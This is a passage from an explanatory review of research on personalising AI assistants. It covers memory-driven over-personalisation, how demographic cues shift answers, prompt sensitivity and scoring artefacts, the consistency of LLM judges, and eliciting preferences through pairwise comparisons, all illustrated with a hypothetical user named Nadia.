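P(i | m, q) ∝ P(q | i, m) × P(i | m)

where i is what the user wants, m the memory and q the request. Suppose that, going by memory alone, there is an 80 percent chance that the user wants rhythmic music and a 20 percent chance that they want something calm. Someone who wanted rhythmic music would ask for "audio to help me sleep" perhaps 2 percent of the time, and someone who wanted calm perhaps 50 percent of the time. The products are 0.016 and 0.10, so the chance that the user wants something calm is about 86 percent. The wording of the request has outweighed the memory.

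This method fixed nearly 80 percent of a set of bad answers from a large commercial assistant. Because the set contained only bad answers, the figure doesn't measure how many good answers the method would spoil. On the paper's own benchmark, which includes preferences the model should use, the method improved the accuracy of judgments about intent by about 35 percent.

Hu and colleagues tested several ways to reduce over-personalisation, including reminders to check relevance, self-criticism, worked examples and two ways of condensing the retrieved memories. The methods that reduced over-personalisation most, by up to 20 percent, also lowered scores on a separate test of how well the model remembered the user, by up to 8.5 percent. The methods that did not lower those scores reduced over-personalisation by at most 6.7 percent.

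Okite and colleagues found that reasoning steps, examples and self-criticism did not reliably help either. For instance, self-criticism helped Mistral 7B but slightly raised breakage in Llama 3.3 70B. Their method, Pref-Aligner, therefore separates answering the question from applying the preferences. The model first answers without seeing any preferences. A second call to the same model receives the answer and the preferences, and edits the answer only if a preference is relevant.

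With Llama 3.3 70B, this cut breakage from 5.6 to 1.1 percent. When the relevant preference was hidden among irrelevant ones, the share of questions on which the model answered incorrectly or ignored the preference fell from 20.9 to 6.8 percent. The paper reports an average improvement of 25 percent, but in its full results this combined error rate hardly changed for Mistral 7B. It rose from 20.5 to 27.4 percent for Qwen3-8B, which often left the answer unedited, and from 34.6 to 88.9 percent for Janus 7B.

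With a capable model, editing the answer afterwards works well for Nadia's preference for short answers at work, because the assistant can work out which column she needs before it cuts the explanation. It works less well for her wheat-free diet in spring, because a recipe written without that information may depend on wheat flour throughout, in which case the second call would have to write a new one.

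## How much do answers change when the same user is described differently?

An assistant might learn that Nadia is a 41-year-old woman from what she says, from a saved memory, or by guessing from her name or old chats. Each of these sources is a persona cue. In experiments, changing the cue but not the fact it conveys leaves most answers the same, but it often changes which groups of users get different answers, and sometimes which group is favoured.

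### Six cues for the same user

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six cues to a user's persona. Two gave a name, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. Two stated the attribute explicitly, such as "I am" followed by a gender, in the same two places. The last two were past conversations, one set written by real people and the other by language models. Each of the ten personas specified only a gender (three options), an ethnic group (four) or an age band (three).

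Seven models (GPT-4o-mini and six open models) answered 1,666 questions. Of these, 500 asked for advice on health, law, government benefits, politics or pay, 500 asked whether a medical claim was true, and 500 came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The other 166 asked for a piece of writing on a political issue. Each cue came in five versions, such as five different names, and each model answered every prompt three times. That makes

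1,666 × 6 × 10 × 5 × 3 × 7 = 10,495,800

answers with a cue, plus 34,986 without one.

Answers under different cues correlated at 0.91 to 0.96, where 1 would mean that the answers fall in the same order under both cues. The correlations were above 0.98 for salary advice and ranged from 0.73 to 0.90 for the medical claims. Correlations between models were lower, at 0.68 to 0.88, so switching models changed the answers more than switching cues did.

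Weeber and colleagues then tested whether different groups got different answers. For each cue, they made 24 comparisons across eight sets of questions and three attributes (age, gender and ethnicity). When users stated the attribute in their own message, 20 of the 24 comparisons showed a significant difference between groups. There were 9 significant differences when the cue was conversations by real people, and only 1 when it was names in the system prompt.

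Both results can be true because the correlations run across all the questions, while the tests compare group averages. A senior engineer will get a much higher salary figure than a junior clerk whichever cue the prompt contains. Suppose that salary answers vary between jobs with a standard deviation of $30,000, and that each cue adds its own variation of $5,000. The correlation between two cues would then be about

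30,000² / (30,000² + 5,000²) ≈ 0.97

so a cue could move the advice by thousands of dollars and hardly affect the correlation. Group averages, on the other hand, are very precise in a study this large. For the Reddit disputes, each persona had 52,500 answers per cue, and with that many a gap of about one percentage point can be significant.

Many of the 20 differences may therefore be too small for a user to notice, but some were larger. When the prompt stated the user's age, models told older people to seek medical care over 10 percentage points more often and suggested salaries up to $5,000 higher. Doctors had checked that the right answers to the medical questions didn't depend on who was asking.

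Which groups received different answers also depended on the cue. Of the nine differences that appeared with real conversations, only two exactly matched the pattern from any other cue. On the Reddit disputes and the political writing, past conversations tended to put Black and White personas in one order, and explicit statements reversed it. For a single user, the effect can look arbitrary. Gemma 3 27B answered yes to one health question when the prompt had no cue or began with a past conversation. When users stated their gender, it answered no to all of them, and when they gave a name, it answered yes only to the man.

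### Why do explicit statements have more effect?

Weeber and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that models don't connect a name or an old conversation with a demographic group, but do take an explicit statement as a sign that the user wants it considered. That inference is reasonable, because someone who writes "I'm 27" before asking about insomnia probably thinks their age is relevant. The other explanation is position, since the user's message comes after the system prompt and closer to the answer.

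There is good evidence that models rarely infer a user's demographic group from indirect cues. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, ran 14.8 million prompts on GPT-5.2 and two small open models, asking for advice about health, pay and the law. They also asked the models to guess each user's race. GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99.3 percent of the time when their race was stated explicitly, 9 to 36 percent of the time from a name, depending on the list of names, and less than 2 percent of the time from a past conversation. A model that hasn't inferred a user's race can't respond to race itself, although it may respond to other features of the name or conversation.

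The argument from position is weaker, because an earlier study found the opposite. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) told six commercial models who the user was, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. They then asked for 200-word descriptions of 50 demographic groups and measured how much the negativity of each description varied with the user described. For five of the six models, it varied more when the information was in the system prompt, most of all for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the system prompt described the user as a socialist, Claude wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo", but when the user's message gave the same information, it described them as people who value pragmatism.

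But the prompts in that study differed in content as well as position. The user's message contained only "I am" and the identity. The system prompt gave the identity and added an instruction to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity". That instruction to personalise could have produced the effect wherever it appeared. In Weeber and colleagues' example, the system prompt states only the user's gender.

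The choice of models may also matter. GPT-4o-mini was the only model in both studies, and the only one for which Neumann and colleagues found no difference between the two positions in these descriptions. In their second experiment, models ranked cases for scarce resources such as donated organs. In every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku, stating the user's identity in the system prompt moved the rankings further from those given to an unidentified user than stating it in the user prompt did. When the identity was only implied by tastes and habits, the larger models showed the reverse.

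Neither study establishes that one position is generally stronger. A fair test would put the same words in both positions. For Nadia's assistant, the instructions around her profile may matter more than where it sits. In Reglos, for example, moving the notes out of the system message without the rules above them would change both the notes' position and the instructions around them.

### Dialect and reversed conclusions

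Tonneau and colleagues avoided the problem of differences between questions swamping the effect of a cue. For each question q, they subtracted the average answer without a cue from the average answer with cue c:

d_c(q) = a_c(q) − a_0(q)

They then correlated these changes instead of the answers themselves. For Black users, names and explicit statements produced fairly similar changes, with a correlation of about 0.84. The changes produced by past conversations correlated with those from the other cues at about 0.7, and the changes produced by African American Vernacular English at only about 0.49. These figures may be slightly too high, because both changes in each pair are measured from the same baseline answer and so share any chance variation in it.

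Unlike the other cues, such as a name or a label, dialect changes the wording of the request. For example, "I have had unexplained weight loss for two days" becomes "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days". GPT-5 nano translated the prompts, and a native speaker of the dialect reviewed them.

The changes were much more alike for Black and White users with the same cue (0.98) than for users of the same race with different cues (0.66). Some of this must come from the prompt's format, since adding a memory line or a long conversation can change the answer for any user. But it also means that a model that appears to respond to a group may largely be responding to how the prompt signals that group.

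Tonneau and colleagues tested nine combinations of model and type of advice. In eight of them, at least two cues led to opposite conclusions about whether Black or White users got higher answers, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. Cues for gender also led to opposite conclusions in eight of the nine. A conclusion based on only one cue would have contradicted the majority of cues 32 percent of the time for race and 23 percent of the time for gender.

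Dialect can also affect an answer even when the model doesn't associate it with a group. OLMo 2 never inferred from the dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed those of the other models. The ratio of answers for dialect prompts to those for standard English prompts ranged from 0.92 to 1.08 across the three types of advice. One possible reason is that the dialect prompts used simpler sentences. A prompt's reading level helped predict the answer in all nine combinations, though the researchers' statistical model explained little of the variation.

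Nadia can correct a wrong age in her profile, but she can't remove the cues in her messages. A model may respond to the terse, informal style of "So which column?" whatever her profile contains.

### What the old conversation was about

Past conversations are the most realistic of these cues, and they contain much more than information about the user's identity. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) added unrelated questions about pay, health, benefits, law and politics to the end of more than 34,000 real English chatbot conversations. Three open models, the largest of them Qwen3.6 27B, then answered the questions.

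Where groups differed significantly in the salaries models suggested, the gap between the two most distinct groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. On the yes-or-no questions, the most distinct groups got different answers to at most two questions out of 50. Yet between two individual conversations, suggested salaries could differ by $20,000, and rates of yes answers by 50 percentage points.

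The topic of the conversation was usually the best predictor of the advice. Llama 3.1 8B suggested higher salaries after a chat about luxury travel and lower ones after a chat about budget travel or job hunting. People who had talked about pets were more likely to be told to see a doctor. Topic partly stands in for demographic group. For example, younger people talk about job hunting more often, so they get slightly lower salary figures on average.

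In one of the two collections of conversations, topic still leaves most of the variation unexplained. Gemma's salary suggestions for two users differed by about $1,680 on average if they had discussed different topics, and by about $1,500 if they had discussed the same one. The gap was only another $25 smaller if they also belonged to the same demographic group. However, the topic labels in that collection were broad, with 22 categories for thousands of conversations, so two users with the same label may have talked about quite different things.

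These results make it harder to interpret the group differences that Weeber and colleagues found using past conversations. They used five conversations per persona and didn't control the topics, so a difference between old and young users could come from what those particular people happened to discuss.

An old chat can influence the answer Nadia gets even if it contains nothing about what she wants. If she asks what salary to request and a memory system retrieves her conversation about an expensive holiday, the model may suggest a higher figure. An instruction in the prompt may not prevent this. Neplenbroek and colleagues told the models not to base their advice on any characteristics of the user, and this worked only for the political questions. The models may not have treated the topic of an earlier chat as a characteristic of the user.

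### Examples, labels or a reminder

Demographic cues are a crude way to describe a person. A profile could instead list examples of what someone likes, or summarise them in a label such as "introverted". *PACIFIC* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared these forms using 1,200 invented preferences, each linked to a high or low score on one of five personality traits. A model had to choose which of four answers would suit a user, without seeing the preference that determined the right answer. In the comparisons below, the prompt included either no preferences or five from other areas of life, sometimes with labels or a reminder. If a user dislikes parties and avoids small talk, for instance, a model could infer that they would probably rather spend a free Saturday with one or two friends than at a crowded event.

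| What the prompt contained | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preferences | 25.8% | 33.8% | 50.5% | 38.0% |
| Five preferences reflecting various traits | 29.3% | 29.5% | 63.5% | 61.5% |
| Five preferences reflecting the relevant trait | 63.0% | 88.8% | 97.5% | 99.3% |
| The same five, with trait labels | 76.0% | 89.0% | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| The same five, with labels on the answers too | 57.3% | 32.8% | 99.0% | 99.5% |
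| Trait labels only, without the preferences | 37.8% | 8.8% | 97.3% | 97.8% |
| The same five, with a reminder to consider personality | 67.0% | 74.8% | 99.0% | 99.3% |

For the two stronger models, the form of the information hardly mattered. Choosing relevant preferences raised Gemini's score by 38 points, while labels and reminders changed it by less than 2. This suggests that, at least with a capable model, selecting the right evidence would help more than formatting it.

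The small models were much more sensitive to changes in the prompt. Labelling the preferences raised Gemma's score by 13 points but did not change Llama's. The reminder lowered Llama's score by 14 points, although a similar sentence had greatly improved answers in PrefEval. It raised Gemma's score by 4 points, which could be chance with 400 questions.

Labels on the answers harmed performance the most. The researchers suggest that models favour answers labelled as high in a trait, as if a low score were a fault. Gemma's results fit this explanation. With only the labels, it got every question right for users high in openness and none right for users low in extraversion. Llama's results don't fit, since it scored 2.5 percent for users high in openness and zero for those low in it. Llama may have misunderstood the format.

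The near-perfect scores overstate how well this would work with real people. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions that it later answered, and GPT-4o-mini checked them. GPT-4o-mini also answered half of them correctly with no information about the user, compared with the quarter expected from guessing. Human annotators picked the intended answer only 78 percent of the time, even though they were shown the preference that determined it. Real people's preferences also don't come sorted by trait. Adding trait labels to the preferences left accuracy unchanged at 82.5 percent on PrefEval's questions, which other researchers had written.

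Evidence from real users' histories also suggests that strong models need little help from the prompt's format. Kusano, Akimoto and Takeoka (2025), in *Revisiting Prompt Engineering*, gave models the past purchases, reviews or clicks of 1,600 people and asked them to rank ten items, one of which the person later chose. They kept the information about each user largely the same and varied the instructions around it, testing 23 types of prompt on eight datasets. Some changes were substantial, such as asking the model to restate the task first, while others had little to do with the task, such as telling it that its name was Frederick or that the result would affect the user's career.

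Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most accurate model, and elaborate prompts raised its cost without a clear benefit over the plain one. Three types of prompt helped cheaper models: restating the task, drawing on background knowledge and following a clearer reasoning process. With one of these prompts, GPT-4.1 mini or Llama 3.3 70B reached about 90 percent of Claude's accuracy at less than a fifth of the cost. Asking for step-by-step reasoning often made recommendations worse.

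### When the model plays the user

In other studies, the model speaks or acts as the person instead of helping them, in order to simulate survey respondents or customers. A model can respond well to a user without being able to imitate them, so results from one task may not apply to the other.

In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) reviewed the prompts in 47 papers and built nine types from them. Each type pairs one of three ways of assigning a role ("You are a Hispanic woman", "Think of a Hispanic woman" or a short interview) with one of three ways of conveying the person's identity (a name, an ordinary description or labels like those on a form). They then had five open models write self-descriptions and social media profiles and answer survey questions as members of different groups.

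Interviews and names led to less stereotyping and to survey answers closer to those of real people. This fits Tonneau and colleagues' finding that a name is a weaker signal of race than a label. Larger models weren't better at the task, and OLMo 2 7B did best. One sign of stereotyping was that, although all the prompts were in English, up to 10.5 percent of the texts for Hispanic personas were in another language, compared with at most 0.8 percent for any other ethnic group.

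Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for LLM Persona Simulation*, had GPT-5 nano predict whether people in five demographic groups would click on an advert for a jelly product. They compared its predictions with a real campaign, in which 974,423 showings led to 3,578 clicks. The prompt included a sentence about "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring online adverts. In one version of the sentence, younger adults "exhibit significantly more" of it than older adults, and in the other they "tend to show much stronger" banner blindness.

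| Description of the person | Mean error, "exhibit" | Mean error, "tend to show" |
|---|---|---|
| Basic demographics | 35.2 clicks | 24.9 clicks |
| With date and personality | 37.4 clicks | 26.1 clicks |
| With date, personality and occupation | 41.1 clicks | 37.7 clicks |

The second wording reduced the error by between 8 and 30 percent. These estimates are rough, because each is an average of three runs and some varied considerably between runs. More importantly for personalisation, the reworded sentence was about how people treat adverts and was the same for every group. The experiment therefore shows that the wording of a general instruction can affect the error, but it doesn't show whether the wording of a person's description has a similar effect.

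A longer user description can make a simulation worse. With the better wording, adding the date, personality and occupation raised the error from 24.9 to 37.7 clicks. But the prompt's general instruction that most users ignore adverts mattered far more than the wording or the added details. Without it, the model predicted 947,516 clicks from demographics alone, about 265 times the true number.

### Rewording a person's tastes

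None of these studies rewords a description of one person's tastes and then checks whether an assistant's answers change. Wang, Mou and colleagues (2026) come closer in *CURP*. They had a language model paraphrase the past writing of 100 users while keeping its meaning, then compared the news headlines that several personalisation methods produced from the original and paraphrased versions. Methods that put the user's history in the prompt produced only moderately consistent headlines across the two versions.

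Their own method was the most consistent. It turns each item in a user's history into a list of numbers and splits the list into four parts. It then replaces each part, e, with the closest pattern, c, from a stored set of 1,000:

Quant(e) = argmin_c ‖e − c‖²

The replacement step makes two wordings identical if they fall close to the same pattern, so the difference between them can't affect the language model's output. This step lowered quality only slightly. Accuracy at tagging films was 62.9 percent with it and 63.4 percent without it, and headlines overlapped slightly less with the ones users had written.

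Consistency isn't always desirable, though. The wording of a writer's past headlines is evidence of their style, and paraphrasing those headlines removes some of it. A method that produces the same new headline from the original and paraphrased versions may be ignoring what makes the writer distinctive. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that discarding the text loses details such as habitual word choice. *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026) is about how personalised writing changes when the stylistic signals that could identify a user are removed.

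The wording of a stated preference can also show how strong it is. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, a prompt instructs a model to rewrite preferences so that their tone reflects their strength, with casual wording for weak preferences and more detail and emotion for strong ones. "I'm not keen on long emails" and "I can't stand long emails" both express a dislike of long emails, but the second is stronger, so an assistant would be right to treat them differently. A test of sensitivity to wording therefore has to use versions that people agree are equally strong.

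Few published studies test how open-ended answers change when the same user's individual tastes are described differently. Most of the large studies vary demographic cues and ask for a number, a yes or no, or a choice from a list. Weeber and colleagues included 166 writing tasks, but they scored only the political stance of the responses, and the groups differed on few of the comparisons. For Nadia, a direct test would put "keep payroll answers short" and "give brief answers to payroll questions" in otherwise identical prompts and collect several answers to each. If answers to the two wordings differed no more than repeated answers to the same wording, the wording of her profile would make little practical difference.

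## What causes prompt sensitivity, and how much of it comes from the way it is measured?

A model can give different answers to two wordings of Nadia's payroll preference that mean the same to her. Some prompt sensitivity is real, because wording changes what a model computes. But much of what researchers have reported came from scoring programs that marked correct answers wrong, and some came from chance.

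### Why can two prompts with the same meaning give different answers?

A model turns each token of a prompt into a list of numbers, transforms these lists in a series of layers, and uses the final layer's output to calculate a probability for every possible next token. Two wordings of the same request start as different numbers, so they lead to the same probabilities only if the layers cancel out the difference.

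Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, use a first-order approximation from calculus to estimate how far the probabilities can differ. Let h₀ and h₁ be the numbers that the two prompts produce at some layer, and y a possible next token. If h₀ and h₁ are close,

log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) ≈ ∇log π(y | h₀) · (h₁ − h₀)

The gradient, ∇log π(y | h₀), lists how strongly the token's log probability responds to a small change in each number. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side can't be larger than the size of the gradient times the distance between the two prompts:

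|Δ log π| ≤ ‖∇log π(y | h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

Suppose the gradient has size 0.05 and the prompts are 20 apart. The log probability can then change by up to 1, which multiplies or divides the probability by up to 2.7. A token with a probability of 30 percent under one wording could have anything from 11 to 82 percent under the other. If that token starts another paragraph, Nadia may get a longer answer. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so one different token can change the rest of the answer.

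Liu and Chu measured both quantities in 11 models with at most four billion parameters. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to compensate, so the upper limit rose. They contrast this with an image classifier, whose layers mostly pulled pictures of the same kind of object closer together. They think language models don't group prompts by meaning in this way, so they have to learn each wording separately.

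The contrast is weaker than it looks. For the image classifier, the researchers scaled all the lists to the same size, which limits the distance to 2. A distance of 70 is possible only without that scaling. The numbers inside a language model tend to grow from layer to layer, so some of the increase could occur even if the prompts stayed equally alike. A high limit on the change also doesn't mean that the change is large, and the approximation is reliable only for small distances.

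An intervention provides more direct evidence. The researchers ran a model on one prompt, replaced its internal numbers at one layer with those from an equivalent prompt, and let the remaining layers finish the calculation. In Qwen1.5 4B, the average difference in log probability was 2.49 without the replacement, a factor of about 12 in probability. It fell to 1.66 when they made the replacement a quarter of the way through the layers, 1.06 at halfway and 0.73 (a factor of about 2) at three-quarters. The distance between the prompts therefore contributes to the difference in output, but this is unsurprising because the replacement gives the model part of the other prompt's calculation.

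### What makes a model less sensitive?

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, compared 50 open models. They broke each model's output score down into the contributions of individual words and combinations of words. In "He is a green hand", for instance, "green" and "hand" jointly suggest a beginner, which neither word does alone. The researchers then made small formatting changes, such as replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS", and measured how much the contributions changed. Four factors reduced sensitivity:

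- Scale: within a series, larger models were less sensitive.
- Fine-tuning: models trained to follow instructions were less sensitive than the base models they came from.
- Dense architecture: dense models use all their weights for every token. They were less sensitive than mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few selected parts of the network. A formatting change may alter which parts the model selects.
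- Few-shot examples: worked examples in the prompt helped, and the first one usually helped most.

These factors mainly stabilised the contributions of single words and small combinations of words. Contributions that depended on many words at once stayed unstable, and the same pattern appeared with paraphrases and open-ended tasks. The study didn't test preferences, but this instability could be a problem for complex ones. With "keep it short, unless I'm checking a contract", for example, the right answer depends on several parts of the prompt together. The contributions also often changed when the model's answer did not, so the measure includes instability that a user would not notice.

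Vague prompts can make sensitivity worse. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten bare prompts with ten that included instructions naming the task and the permitted answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B averaged 43.6 percent with the bare prompts, with a standard deviation of 14.4 points between versions. With instructions, it averaged 57.0 percent, and the standard deviation fell to 0.6 points. Instructions didn't always help, and they lowered accuracy on a news classification task. Still, a user profile containing only "likes detail" doesn't specify what kind of detail, so a small change in wording might change how a model interprets it. An entry such as "wants the reason for each step in a bread recipe" leaves less open to interpretation.

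Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, also recommend specific language. They tested 12,000 instructions in 11 versions each, and an LLM judge scored the answers from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average scores varied less between versions (R² = 0.70), and the most reliable ones tended to contain specialist terms and explicit directions. Part of this relationship is arithmetic, because an average close to 100 leaves little room for variation, and one bad answer both lowers the average and increases the spread. Some versions also added irrelevant background or deliberate vagueness, which goes beyond rewording. Better evidence is that using a program to rewrite prompts with such terms and directions reduced variance by 40.7 percent on coding tasks.

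Typing errors do more damage than paraphrases. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The most harmful word-level change, such as a typo or odd spacing, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by an average of 6.5 points, while the most harmful paraphrase lowered it by 0.4. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the losses were 9.3 and 5.7 points. Selecting the worst result from each group of changes exaggerates these losses somewhat. Liu and Chu found a similar order inside their models. Typos usually changed the internal representation of a prompt more than spacing and punctuation did, and paraphrases changed it least. Custom instructions that Nadia types on her phone may therefore be less reliable than a tidy summary written by a language model.

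Romanou and colleagues also estimate that changes to the prompt account for more than a quarter of the variance in correctness for the two commercial models and about half for most of the open ones. They treat these shares as upper limits because they ran each prompt only once and so couldn't separate the effect of the prompt from chance.

### How much comes from the scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. One common method compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token instead of letting the model write an answer. If the prompt leads the model to begin with "I have chosen option B", all four letters may have tiny probabilities, and comparing them means little. Another method matches the words of an answer against a reference, so "fifty years" gets only half marks when the reference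 is "50 years".

One study tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. It scored the answers with the usual scoring programs where these existed, and again with an LLM judge that compared each answer with the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy as scored by the usual program ranged from 25 to 90 percent across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

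Rigid scoring also made the ranking of models depend on the template. The table shows the average correlation between rankings from different templates.

| Benchmark | Rigid scoring | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The sixth benchmark, SimpleQA, had no rigid scoring method to compare against, but its correlation with the judge was 0.81. MATH didn't change because its scoring program already recognised different ways of writing the same answer. The other four rows are rough because each covers only four models, and swapping two neighbours in a ranking of four lowers a perfect correlation to 0.8. The improvement is still large, and it isn't confined to recent models. Llama 2 7B's standard deviation fell from 14.1 points to 1.8 when the judge replaced rigid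 scoring.

Liu and Chu's measurements may contain some of the same artefact. They tracked the log probability of the correct option's letter, but only some of their templates asked for a letter. When that probability falls, the model may still be about to give the same answer in a sentence.

Stable averages can also conceal changes in individual answers, which can cancel out in a benchmark score but still affect a user who asks a single question. Hua and colleagues asked people to mark one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, with each question put to the model in all 12 templates. On 27 percent of the questions, the model was right with some templates and wrong with others. For the difficult science questions in GPQA Diamond, the figure was 48 percent. The models always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling doesn't explain these changes.

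### What if no single answer is correct?

The case against rigid scoring applies well to multiple-choice tests of personalisation, but less well to open-ended answers, because the judge has no reference answer to compare them with. A judge can also miss differences that matter when a preference concerns style. Hua and colleagues' judge could treat "B" and a paragraph that ends by choosing B as the same answer, but to Nadia at work they are very different. If a judge ignored such differences, the model would look stable even when its answers varied in ways she cares about.

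A judge that does assess style or suitability is less stable itself. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested 25 LLM judges in response to Hua and colleagues' argument. Each judge assessed the same material twice with identical instructions and again with reworded ones. The cost of rewording is the agreement between wordings minus the judge's agreement with itself:

ΔJSS = JSS_para − JSS_rep

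On average, rewording the instructions reduced agreement by 18.1 percentage points when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. It reduced agreement by 5.7 points when they judged whether a statement was true, 4.5 when they chose the better of two responses and 3.4 when they chose the more relevant passage. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, gave the same coherence rating 91.6 percent of the time with identical instructions and 73.6 percent of the time with reworded ones.

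These averages omit results from judges that agreed with themselves less than 90 percent of the time. Including those results reduces the loss for coherence to 15.8 points, because inconsistent judges have less agreement to lose. Coherence ratings resemble the scores in many tests of personalised answers, so those scores may also depend a good deal on how the researchers worded the judge's instructions.

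*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) compared how consistently language-model judges and people made assessments when their instructions were reworded. Across five wordings, the models' average agreement (kappa) was 0.47 to 0.69 for checking answers against facts or evidence, but only 0.26 to 0.39 for more subjective assessments. Ten people given the same reworded instructions reached about 0.80. The researchers had turned off nearly all random variation in the models. When they kept the instructions identical and turned the variation up to a common setting, agreement fell from 0.89 to 0.39, so chance alone can cause about as much disagreement as rewording.

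This matters when someone tests paraphrases of a user profile. The judge usually needs a description of the user's preferences too, and if it receives the paraphrased profile, a change in the score could come from either the judge or the model that wrote the answer. Giving the judge the same description for every paraphrase removes this ambiguity.

Wording still seems to matter in open-ended tasks. *AlienBench* (2026) asks models to describe creatures on another planet and scores how novel they are. Across six wordings of the request, correlations between model rankings ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75. One model's average novelty score was 5.16 with the original wording and between 5.27 and 7.97 with the others. However, one paraphrase drops the instruction to imagine, which arguably changes the task.

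*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports more stability for descriptions of people. In two Qwen models, paraphrasing the descriptions hardly changed the average distance between the internal representations of different people. The models' answers may still have changed, because a paraphrase could move all the representations in the same direction without changing the distances between them.

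### Separating the effect of wording from chance

A model that samples its answers can give different answers to the same prompt. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10 to 34 percent of the variance in creative output to this randomness. Comparing one answer from each wording therefore can't show whether the wording made a difference.

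Suppose a researcher writes five paraphrases of Nadia's profile and tests each on its own 100 questions. The percentages of answers that suit her are 62, 70, 58, 74 and 66. The average is 66, and the variance between paraphrases is

s² = (16 + 16 + 64 + 64 + 0) / 4 = 40 squared points

Some of this would arise even if all five paraphrases were equally good. With a true success rate of 66 percent and 100 independent questions, chance contributes

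0.66 × 0.34 / 100 ≈ 0.0022

or about 22 squared points. That leaves about 18 for wording, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4 points (√17.6 ≈ 4.2). The gap of 16 points between the best and worst paraphrase makes the effect of wording look much larger than that.

The estimate of 4 points is very uncertain. If wording had no effect, five scores would still vary at least this much about 13 percent of the time. Assuming the effects of different paraphrases are normally distributed, the 95 percent confidence interval for their standard deviation runs from zero to about 18 points. The table shows how larger tests would narrow the interval if the estimate stayed at 4.2 points.

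| Paraphrases | Questions for each | Total answers | 95% interval for the wording effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 0 to 18 points |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 2 to 13 points |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 2 to 7 points |

Asking more questions reduces the chance variation in each score, but it doesn't make five paraphrases a better sample of all the ways to describe Nadia. Thirty paraphrases give a narrower interval with fewer answers in total. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) uses thirty, combining ten persona wordings with three tones. It measures chance variation separately by running one of the prompts with ten random seeds.

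Testing every paraphrase on the same questions would also help, because no paraphrase could then score higher by getting easier ones. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the variance due to the choice of questions from the variance due to the model's sampling, and only the second would count as chance when the questions are shared. Suppose that, of 100 shared questions, the model always succeeds on 56, always fails on 24 and succeeds half the time on 20. The average is still 66 percent, but chance now contributes only 5 squared points. If the five scores were the same as before, the estimated effect of wording would be about 6 points (√35 ≈ 5.9). Subtracting 22 would remove too much in this design, so the researcher should run each paraphrase several times to measure the chance variation directly.

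None of these calculations can show whether the paraphrases mean the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explicitly assumes that they do, and requires the task, answer format and scoring to stay fixed across versions. If one version of Nadia's profile contains a request for short payroll answers and another adds the word "always", a model that treats the two differently may have interpreted both correctly.

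## What can questions, decoding methods or training capture that a profile cannot?

Rewording a profile can't add a preference that the profile leaves out. An assistant can instead ask the user to choose between answers, or ask about particular preferences. It can also adjust the probability of each word as the model writes. These methods leave the answering model's weights unchanged, whereas training changes them so that the model can learn from people's choices the preferences they never put into words.

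### Choosing between finished answers

Nadia can't describe the kind of recipe writer she likes, but she could probably recognise one. Pădurean and colleagues propose a method, UserAlign, that relies on this ability. A model writes 20 different answers to a user's question. The program shows the user two at a time, and the user picks the better one, until the program identifies which of the 20 suits them best.

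The program uses the same model of choice as the brownie example, in which a user's unknown weights, θ, determine how much each feature of an answer matters. For written answers, the features are 64 numbers from a standard text-embedding model. Each round has four steps:

1. Estimate θ from the choices so far, and take the answer that scores highest under that estimate.
2. Among all the values of θ that still fit the choices, find the one under which another answer would beat this favourite by the widest margin.
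3. Stop if that margin is below a set threshold. Otherwise, show the user both answers.
4. Rule out every θ that would have favoured the answer the user rejected.

The fourth step treats every choice as error-free, so one careless click can rule out the user's true taste, but a more cautious version needed many more comparisons. The program searches for the answer most likely to overturn its current guess, so it can also separate users who made the same choice for different reasons, if the pool contains suitable answers.

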